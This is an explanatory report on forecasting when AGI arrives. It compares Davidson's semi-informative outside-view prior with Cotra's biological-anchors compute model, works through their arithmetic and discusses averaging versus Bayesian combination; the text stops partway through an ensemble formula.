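# Combining outside-view priors with compute models in forecasts of when AGI arrives

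## The two kinds of forecast and what it means to join them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. This definition comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The definition covers both a single program that does everything and a collection of narrower programs working together. AGI has been one of the central aims of AI research since the field began at Dartmouth in 1956. Forecasts of when it will arrive come in two main kinds.

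One kind of forecast starts from how often comparable ambitions have succeeded and how many years people have tried to build AGI without success. The other starts from an ingredient, usually the computation that training would take, and estimates when somebody could afford enough of it. Open Philanthropy staff produced a long example of each within a year. Davidson's forecast, which is of the first kind, gives roughly an 11% chance of AGI by 2050. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which is of the second kind, gives a 47% chance of a closely related event by the same year. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed these forecasts and several others, found that a combined date depends heavily on how much weight each forecast gets, and even more on the method of combining them.

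### Inside and outside views

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" are older than AI forecasting. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the book would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the book took eight more years to finish.

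Kahneman was struck that Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic guess. The team had forecast from its plan and its progress so far, which is the inside view. Fox's second answer came from what had happened to similar projects, which is the outside view. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that second answer a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that a plan-based forecast is far from it.

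Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why planners underestimate how long projects take. Each thing that could delay a building, such as a strike, a late delivery or freak weather, is unlikely, so planners leave it out. But the chance that at least one of them happens may be large. With ten independent mishaps at 10% each, it is 65%. An estimate based only on how long such buildings usually take includes these delays without the forecaster having to imagine any of them. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed the same error to anchoring on plans and scenarios.

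The outside view is hard to apply to AGI because there is no earlier AGI to compare it with. Kahneman and Tversky described the date of a cure for leukemia as a similar, essentially unique question, which an expert has to answer from the particulars of the case. Davidson got around this problem by drawing looser comparisons with other ambitious research and counting AI's failures so far.

People also use the labels inconsistently. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* lists other contrasts that people express with the same words, such as one's own reasoning against a view that takes account of other people's, and notes a proposal to drop the terms. Epoch AI classifies Cotra's model as an inside view. But Cotra, talking to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, spoke of "biological anchors and general outside views", a group that also included Davidson's prior, because she too was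 reasoning from something that already exists, the brain. In this report, "inside view" means a forecast from a model of the steps or inputs that would produce the thing being forecast. By that definition, her model is an inside view that takes some of its inputs from biology.

### Distributions, priors and likelihoods

Both kinds of forecast are cumulative distributions, because a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. For each year *t*, the distribution gives the probability *F(t)* that AGI has arrived by the end of that year. The median is the year in which the curve passes 50%. Subtracting the values for two years gives the probability of arrival between them, so a forecast of 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050 gives a 39% chance that AGI arrives from 2031 through 2050. The curve may never reach 100%. The tail mass is 1 − *F(2100)*, the probability that AGI arrives after 2100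 or never.

Prior, likelihood and posterior are terms from a separate operation, revising a distribution when evidence comes in. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the results for all the hypotheses sum to one.

Fox's figure of a 40% failure rate for textbook teams gives prior odds of finishing of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the teams that eventually finish have half their chapters drafted by the third year, but only 20% of the teams that fail do. Having half the chapters drafted by then is three times as probable for a team that will finish as for one that will fail. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or a posterior probability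 of 82%. If teams that fail drafted chapters just as fast, the Bayes factor would be 1 and the chapters would be no evidence of whether a team will finish.

### How a compute model produces dates

Forecasting AGI from computer power goes back at least to the 1990s. In the interview with Filan, Cotra described an older argument that she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Forecasters estimated how powerful a computer the brain is, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected AGI once a machine that powerful cost $1,000 or $10,000. These forecasts tended to land between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had estimated the wrong cost, because a computer able to run a brain is of little use without the program, and finding the program, which in present-day AI means training a model, costs far more than running it.

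She also preferred biology because the more obvious method, plotting what AI could do in 1970, 2000 and 2020 and extending the line, needs a measure of AI's abilities, and nobody agrees on one. People had told her both that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was a thousand years away, and that it had solved vision, hearing and language and needed only a couple more years to put them together. Computation at least has a unit, the FLOP (one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on a computer), and one can count the FLOP in a training run.

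The calculation begins with an estimate of the brain's computation, centered on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This assumes that the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each fire about once a second and that each firing takes one to ten FLOP. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the computation inside a neuron would have to be more than a thousand times that of a synapse's firing to dominate the total. This is the reply to the usual objection that neurons may do a good deal of hidden computation. Cotra then raised the estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁶. Human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones (she compares cameras with eyes), which was a reason for a larger increase, but a model could change the world without matching everything a brain does, which was a reason for a smaller one.

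Next comes training. A network running at that speed, with the proportions of the networks of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The computation needed to set them is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K P*^α

where *F* is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second (the time it takes to process what a person would take in during one second), *P* is the number of parameters, and *K P*^α is the number of data points needed to train that many. She took α to be about 0.8, so that data requirements grow a little more slowly than the model does.

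*H* is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is about a second for a model that predicts the next word. It might be ten minutes for a model learning StarCraft from wins and losses, and years for an animal whose only feedback is whether it reproduced. The compute required is proportional to the horizon, so going from seconds to weeks raises it about a millionfold. The horizon was the largest source of her uncertainty, and she split the network estimate into three to cover it.

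Three further anchors skip some or all of these steps. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. That is a billion seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP. She shifted its median up by about three orders of magnitude, mainly because machines already needed far more practice than people did. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. It assumes 10¹⁶ seconds of history and about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each averaging about 10⁴ FLOP per second, the rate for a nematode worm. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor keeps the brain's running speed but allows only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million.

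The table gives her weights, with medians as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* reports them.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain growing to adulthood, shifted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | brain's speed, genome's parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
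| Long-horizon network | feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Each anchor is a wide distribution. Epoch AI gives a full range from 10²⁴ FLOP, at the bottom of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵² FLOP, at the top of the evolution anchor. Cotra put the spread more loosely at about 22 orders of magnitude.

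Some of the anchors gave significant probability to amounts of computation that companies could already buy, yet no company had built transformative AI. Cotra corrected for this before mixing the anchors. AlphaStar, the StarCraft system that DeepMind trained in 2019, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero, reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ by steadily less, left those above 10²⁷ alone, and then rescaled each distribution. She calls this a loose approximation to a Bayesian update. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon network about 10%, and the rest under 5% each. Her forecast therefore already accounts for the failure to build transformative AI by 2020.

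The second half of the model deals with money and uses three trends. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by anchor. The price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

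Rough arithmetic shows how these trends produce dates. At AlphaStar's price, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, cheaper hardware lets that money buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms make this equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020. The three trends together then add an order of magnitude about every two and a half years until spending reaches its ceiling around 2042, after which each further order of magnitude takes nearly four years. At these rates, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in about 2037, the medium-horizon median in 2044 and the long-horizon median in 2054. The evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes affordable in 2070 at the earliest, and somewhat later once the limits on hardware and algorithms take effect.

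So a requirement a billion times larger delays the date by only thirty-odd years. That is why a model whose main input is uncertain by twenty-odd orders of magnitude can still put most of its probability within one century. It also means that the dates depend as much on the growth trends as on the brain estimates, although the brain estimates take up far more of the report.

For the full forecast, Cotra did this with whole distributions. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted mixture that lies below the amount of compute somebody could afford that year. In 2020 this gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. Of the remaining 22%, 10 points come from the bottom row of the table, because she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century if it required more compute than the evolution anchor.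 She thought 25% for that row was also defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her 2020 figures are now out of date, and later compute models start from different inputs.

She told Filan that choosing the anchors' weights was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. Giving every anchor equal weight barely moved the median, but it changed the probability for the next five or ten years quite a lot, which matters because her employer cared most about that period.

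### What the spread leaves out

All of this uncertainty is about how much computation transformative AI requires and how much is affordable. The curve estimates when the affordable amount will reach the required amount, and Cotra used that date as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. The proxy fails if something else holds AI back, such as a shortage of training data or of suitable environments for a model to practice in, and widening the anchors would not fix this. Epoch AI notes that the model also ignores new kinds of hardware and outside shocks.

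There are still reasons to treat computation as the bottleneck. Many methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation to run them on. Between 2010 and 2022, the computation used in large training runs grew about ten-billionfold, whereas algorithmic efficiency, on the measure Cotra relied on, improved 44-fold in six years. This supports the view that computation was the main constraint over that period. It is a further assumption that computation will remain the main constraint for another thirty years, and the model has no parameter for it.

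Cotra's model also leaves out how long training takes. Filan pointed out that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine doing 10²⁰ per second would last about three centuries. Cotra answered that training parallelizes surprisingly well, since a run over 100 million data points may need only a thousand sequential steps. She was less sure of this for the anchors with the longest horizons, and granted that training time might push the late end of her forecast later. The forecast could also be too late, because several specialized systems might together transform the economy before anyone could afford the single large model whose cost she was estimating.

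She guessed that uncertainty of this sort, from outside the model, was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it. No calculation supports that guess, and it is hard to see what one would look like. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forecaster who reworked her spreadsheet wanted to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown unknowns, but could do so only by adjusting the anchor weights until the final curve looked right. The forecaster warned readers not to take the resulting weights seriously.

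### AGI and transformative AI

Davidson and Cotra also forecast different events. Davidson forecasts when AGI will arrive, while Cotra forecasts when transformative AI will, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution's. She took this to mean economic growth ten times faster, with the world economy doubling in two and a half years instead of the current twenty-five or so. She called transformative AI "slightly broader" than AGI. A transformative model could be superhuman at some tasks, have gaps at others, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

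Other authors use different thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, focuses on AI that automates scientific and technological advance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, require AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stress that this is much more demanding than AGI that is superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven. Davidson's definition also includes the cost condition. AI that is cheap but uneven might well speed up growth tenfold without meeting his definition, so transformative AI would probably come first, if the order matters at all.

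Epoch AI averages such forecasts anyway but advises extra caution. For this pair, at least, we can estimate how much the difference in definitions matters. As published, the two forecasts for 2100 are 58 percentage points apart. Suppose AGI in Davidson's sense always arrived fifty years after transformative AI, which is surely too long a lag. Cotra's curve would then imply a 47% chance of AGI by 2100, still 27 points above the roughly 20% that Davidson's prior gives. The definitions can therefore explain only part of the gap. For pairs of forecasts that are closer together, the difference in definitions could easily explain the whole gap.

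### Two ways to join the forecasts

The first way treats the outside view and the compute model as members of equal standing in an ensemble and takes a weighted average of their distributions: *F(t)* = *w* × *F*ₒᵤₜₛᵢ𝒹ₑ*(t)* + (1 − *w*) × *F*꜀ₒₘₚᵤₜₑ*(t)*.

Here *w* is the weight on the outside view. The second way is to take the outside view as the prior and update it on the compute model's findings. The probability of each arrival date is then proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of those findings given that date.

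Forecasts that are averaged can have equal standing without having equal weight. When Epoch AI's staff averaged five models, they gave Cotra's a weight of 0.50 and Davidson's 0.28, but each was treated as a complete answer to when AGI will arrive, and their order didn't affect the average. In the Bayesian version, the two kinds of forecast have different roles. The outside view supplies a prior distribution over dates, and the compute model has to supply a likelihood. But the compute model's output is another distribution over dates, so anyone who wants to update on it must first decide how probable such an output would be if AGI were going to arrive in 2040, or in 2140.

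Kahneman and Tversky expressly denied that an outside view is a prior by its nature, so the definition of an outside view does not settle the matter in favor of the second way. They classed information about similar cases as data, and defined a prior as whatever one believed before the next piece of information came in. A forecaster could therefore start from the compute model and treat the base rates as new evidence.

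Their own remedy for bad forecasts was to start from the average of the reference class and adjust toward one's impression of the particular case, adjusting further the better such impressions had predicted past outcomes. A publisher can measure this for novels by comparing old hunches with old sales. Compute models of AGI can't be checked this way because AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have to rely on argument to decide how far to adjust.

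## How the semi-informative prior gets its probabilities

An outside-view forecast of AGI has to derive a probability from a record with no successes. Dividing successes by attempts gives zero, which would mean AGI is certain never to arrive. Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the opposite case, a record with no failures, when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. It follows that after *N* sunrises in a row, the probability of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), a result known as the rule of succession. Dividing successes by attempts would give the same answer if we had already seen one sunrise and one failure before the first day.

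In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson began by applying the rule to AI. Each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 counts as a trial, which makes 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance that 2021 also fails is 65/66, the chance that 2022 then fails is 66/67, and so on. When we multiply the sixteen fractions up to the end of 2036, everything cancels except 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. (He used 2036 throughout because Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had in 2016 put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.)

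Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule leaves out that knowledge and lowers the probability only for the failures since then, so the 20% still reflects some of the original optimism.

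### The update formula

Davidson kept the idea of trials with a constant, unknown chance of success, but allowed other starting beliefs about what that chance is. He drew them from the beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes Laplace's flat one. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then

*E(p)* = 1 / (γ + *n*/α)

*E(p)* is the average of the possible values of *p*, weighted by their probabilities. The number of failed trials so far is *n*. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure, and γ is one divided by it, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 makes γ equal to 300. The number of virtual successes is α, and the smaller it is, the more a given number of failures lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule sets γ to 2 and α to 1, which gives an estimate of 1/66 after 64 failures.

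The formula comes from counting imaginary trials together with real ones. Suppose the starting belief is equivalent to α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. The first-trial probability is the share of successes, α/(α + β). After *n* real failures, the probability of success on the next trial is α/(α + β + *n*), and dividing the top and bottom by α gives the formula.

In Davidson's central case, the first-trial probability is 1/300 and there is one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. With one virtual success the yearly fractions cancel as before, so the chance of success within the next *k* trials is *k*/(γ − 1 + *n* + *k*). For the sixteen years to 2036 this is 16/379, or 4.2%.

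The same expression shows that decades of failure are weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than people often assume. With *n* set to zero, it gives 5.1% for the first sixteen years of research, so 64 years without AGI have lowered the sixteen-year probability by less than one percentage point. Under Laplace's rule, they lower it from 94% to 20%. A long run of failures is strong evidence only if quick success seemed likely at the start. Davidson concluded that, within his framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

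Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by looking at which updates seemed sensible. Suppose AGI started with a chance of 1/100 a year and a century went by without it. With a tenth of a virtual success the chance drops to 1/1100, with one it drops to 1/200, and with ten it drops only to 1/110. He thought the first drop was too large and the last too small, and settled on values between a half and one. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested using more virtual successes if AGI closely resembles one class of projects that are all about equally hard, because a forecaster can then be confident about its difficulty. They suggested fewer if it loosely resembles several classes that differ a good deal. At a first-trial probability of 1/300 the choice matters little, since using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the 4.2% only to 3.6%.

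The starting date matters about as little. Counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a machine with the brain's estimated computing speed, gives a 4.8% probability of AGI by 2036. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, gives 0.22% if every year has equal weight. But a year in the Bronze Age did less to bring AGI closer than a year in the twentieth century, so Davidson weighted the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress. This reduced the seven millennia before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials, which puts the probability near 3%.

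### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Most of the forecast therefore depends on the first-trial probability, which comes from the reference classes. For each class, Davidson estimated how likely such a project is to succeed within some number of years, then worked back to the first-trial probability that would give that answer. With one virtual success, 1/300 corresponds to a 25% chance in the first century of research, and 1/100 to about 50%. This also solves the problem of trial length. If the chance over the first century stays fixed, switching from yearly to monthly trials just lowers the chance per trial to match.

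He considered ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop to be the most relevant class. He listed eleven successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. A list of only successes overstates the odds, and he tried to allow for that. He thought such a field had more than a 3% chance of reaching its goal in a century, which puts the first-trial probability above 1/3000. A conservative estimate of 25% in a century gives 1/300, and an optimistic one of 50% in fifty years gives 1/50.

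Davidson next checked that the method would not predict too many breakthroughs in other fields. In 2020, researchers were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. If each were given a high first-trial probability, the method would predict more of these technologies than is reasonable to expect. Expecting fewer than half a technology of this kind per decade limits the first-trial probability to 1/100, and expecting fewer than a quarter limits it to 1/300. The same concern applies to goals such as turning lead into gold. Davidson answered that he would use different inputs for alchemy, with a much earlier start date, more weight on impossibility and hardly any researchers.

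Past developments that transformed work and society gave another upper limit. If there have been two on AGI's scale, and the chance of one in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, AGI's first-trial probability should be below 1/130. Finally, the research group AI Impacts had studied how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class had the best data, but he thought it resembled AGI the least.

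Based on these classes, he favored a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all the arguments fairly weak and said one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. The range also depends on judgment, which may not be obvious from the list of classes. The optimistic estimate from the class he trusted most, 1/50, is above the range, and the limits that exclude it come from classes he trusted less. Reviewers proposed further classes, including hard business problems and the time from a technology's conception to its realization, as with computers from Babbage to Turing, but he did not work out what probabilities these would give.

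### Three kinds of trial

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore also defined trials by the inputs to research. In his second version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He justified this with a standard economic model of research,

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L* *A*^φ

where *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Provided φ is less than 1, *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is total researcher-years. Every 1% increase in *R* then raises the technology by the same percentage. If each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% increase in *R*. The condition on φ fits the history of the twentieth century, when the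 number of researchers grew exponentially and technology's growth rate stayed roughly constant.

Counting single researcher-years would have been simpler, but it would put nearly all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, and within about twenty years as long as the field grows exponentially. He thought nobody knew enough to be that precise.

To set the first-trial probability for these new trials, he assumed that the calendar-year figures suit a typical research field, one growing at 4.3% a year as American research did from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing at about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so it gets roughly two and a half trials for every one in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 failures and the next sixteen as about 40 new trials, which gives a probability of 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The result is sensitive to the growth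 rate assumed for the typical field. If that rate is 8.6%, the probability falls to 5.1%.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This version requires a way to convert researcher-years into computation. Davidson based the conversion on a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, which Cotra also relied on. That gain equals five and a half halvings of the computation needed, and total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

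He also had to forecast how far computation would grow from the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of about $4.6 million. He assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the largest training run would then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Spending of $100 million gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, and $100 billion gives 13%. His central figure rose to 15% when he included biological estimates of the computation required, with half the weight on a late starting date.

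The table gives Coefficient Giving's published probability of AGI by 2036 under each definition. "Low" and "high" refer mainly to the first-trial probability, and the late start is about 2000.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

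Most of the difference in the central column comes from how fast the inputs were growing. Computation was growing fastest, so the years to 2036 contain more chances of success relative to the failures already seen. A forecaster who had already allowed for rapid growth when choosing the calendar-year figure would count that growth twice by moving down the table. Davidson tried to avoid this, but he chose that figure by judgment, so it's hard to tell whether he succeeded.

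### The combined forecast

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. Weighting the three central figures this way gives about 8.1%. His full calculation also shifts weight among the rules as failures accumulate, and it gives 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2100.

Davidson's low estimates of the probability of AGI are 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100. For these, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out computation, and assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. His high estimates are 18% by 2036 and 35% by 2100. For these, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, puts most of the weight on researchers and computation, and mostly counts trials from 2000. He set the weights by intuition.

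The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting an ideal mathematical paper, which makes its assumptions clear in the introduction, with papers whose readers must dig for them. Readers of the semi-informative priors report have to search for many of its assumptions. Even those that look like technical details, such as the growth rate of a typical field or the exchange rate between researchers and computation, can each change the result by several percentage points.

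The probability of AGI also rises much faster before 2036 than after, by an average of half a percentage point a year from 2021 to 2036 and less than a fifth of a point a year over the rest of the century. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the probability at about 6% by 2030 and 10% by about 2044. The slowdown is partly due to accumulating failures, but much of it comes from the forecasts of inputs. In these, the number of researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% afterward, while spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion and then stops growing.

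Davidson thought the near-term probabilities were too high because the framework doesn't account for how far the AI of 2020 was from AGI. For readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, he repeated the calculation on that assumption. The probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years were left.

### Impossibility and the long tail

Every version of the model implies that AGI will eventually arrive if the inputs keep growing, unless a separate hypothesis that AGI is impossible is included. The weight on that hypothesis rises with each failed trial, because every trial would fail if AGI were impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial per calendar year, an initial weight of 10% grows to about 12% by 2020. An initial weight of 20% grows to 23% and lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

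The increase is much larger for higher first-trial probabilities. At 1/10, an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible rises to 67%, so somebody who at first expected AGI within a decade or so would now have to think it probably impossible. Davidson found updates of that size implausible and took them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

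Most of the 80% that he leaves for arrival after 2100 or never covers cases in which AGI is possible but takes a very long time. The next table assumes calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, and shows how slowly the probability of a long wait declines, as seen from 1956.

| Years of effort | Chance AGI takes longer, one virtual success | Chance AGI takes longer, half a virtual success |
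|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 71% |
| 300 | 50% | 58% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% |
| 40,000 | 0.7% | 6% |

This is a power law. Far out in the tail, the chance of waiting longer than *Y* years is proportional to *Y*^−α. Doubling the wait halves this chance with one virtual success, but reduces it by only about 30% with half a virtual success. If AGI instead had a known, fixed chance of 1/300 each year, the probability of waiting more than 1,200 years would be under 2%. The difference arises because *p* is unknown. After a thousand years of failure, the values of *p* that remain credible are mostly tiny, so the next thousand years look unpromising too. Davidson considered this reasonable because ten thousand years of failed effort should make people less hopeful about the next year than they were at the start.

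Trials based on research effort have a still longer tail. If the number of researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays level, each further 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the one before. In that case, 40% of the probability lies beyond 150 years of effort, and 28% lies beyond 1.2 million years. The last figure seems implausible on its own. Davidson said he had no strong intuitions about tails and did not use them to choose his inputs. The far tail deserves less trust than his figure for 2036 because it is a by-product of assumptions made for other purposes.

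### Is research a series of trials?

The formula gives the first year of AI research the highest chance of producing AGI, although nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when the field was a year old. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected to the idea of a clear-cut first trial whose probability affects those of all later trials, and called the prior "not even 'semi-informative'". Research builds on itself, and a breakthrough or a government ban on the work can suddenly change the odds.

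Davidson agreed that the assumption is false and tested how much it matters. In his conjunctive model, AGI requires several independent achievements, such as automating teaching and automating driving, and each has its own semi-informative prior. The probability of AGI by a given year is the product of their probabilities. To isolate the effect on the shape of the curve, he kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. With two achievements, each must then have a 50% chance in the first century, which requires a first-trial probability of 1/100.

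The yearly chance of AGI now starts near zero, climbs, and passes the original model's after 25 to 50 years. By 2020 the two-part model gives AGI a higher chance than the original does, 5.4% by 2036 compared with 4.2%. With a hundred parts, the chance is 6.9%. The total probability over the first century is still fixed at 25%, so lowering it in the early decades raises it in the later ones.

He also simulated a sequential model, in which the steps must come one after another and each trial can complete at most one. The yearly chance is even lower in the early years, and with ten steps it takes about fifty years to overtake the original model's. After that, the two chances stay within a factor of about two of each other.

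Both results assume we don't know how much of the work is done, so only one step might remain. Suppose instead we knew that three independent achievements were all still missing after 64 years. Even with Laplace's very generous 50% first-trial probability for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8%, though it rises to 22% by 2120. Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because we usually learn something about the other hard problems in AI when we solve one. Still, a skeptic who can show that several separate problems remain has a much stronger case than one who points only to the years of failure. Davidson deliberately kept such judgments about the state of AI out of his prior.

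His more general answer was that the prior doesn't need trials. It can be treated as a distribution over the total time, research or computation that AGI will require, and one can then ask whether a different distribution would change the results. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 and the yearly chance stays at 1/300 despite every failure, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.2%, compared with 4.2% in the central case. He expected any reasonable alternative to change the probability by less than a factor of two, as long as it kept the same assumptions about how difficult AGI initially seemed, how much weight past failures carry and how fast inputs grow. He admitted that this argument was not conclusive.

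This defense answers the complaint about the first year, because Davidson never estimated that year's probability directly. But he then has to justify the 25% chance of success in the first century. Someone who thinks AGI has so many independent parts that a century is far too short would instead set the probability over the first 500 years, and could get a much lower probability for 2036. Davidson thought this view deserved some weight but that it was unreasonable to be confident in it, and he allowed for it by increasing the weight on AGI being impossible.

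### Counting insights and growth modes

Other outside views use different histories, such as the record of past insights in AI. A forecaster lists the insights that have contributed to AI, estimates how fast they arrive, and adopts a distribution for how many AGI will need in total. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have found 100 insights and find two more each year. Laplace's rule, with each insight as a trial, gives about a 50% chance that the next 100 will be enough, so the median arrival time is about fifty years from now.

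Epoch AI connects this kind of estimate, which tries to measure what fraction of the progress is complete, with earlier work by the Median Group, a research organization. The estimate uses the content of the field's progress, which Davidson's prior ignores. But somebody has to decide what counts as an insight, and listing twice as many minor discoveries doesn't show that the field has gone twice as far.

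A second method looks at changes between growth modes, which are long periods in which economic output doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson has described three such modes, based on hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If each mode ends after output has multiplied by a similar factor, the size of today's economy gives a rough idea of when the next might begin. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined a related pattern in which world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, although income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

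The growth method relies on only two past transitions, and it forecasts when growth will speed up, whatever the cause. This makes it closer to a forecast of transformative AI than of AGI, and even then it must assume that AI will start the next growth mode.

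## Averaging the forecasts as equal members of an ensemble

By the end of 2022, forecasters had built several explicit models of when AGI or transformative AI would arrive, with medians from the 2050s to some time after the year 3000. AGI had not arrived, so no model had a record of success that could settle which to trust. A forecaster who finds several of them plausible can keep them all and divide their confidence among them. Epoch AI did this in a literature review of January 2023, using the formula

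*P*(TAI) = *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(TAI | *A*₁) + … + *P*(*A*ₙ) × *P*(TAI | *A*ₙ)

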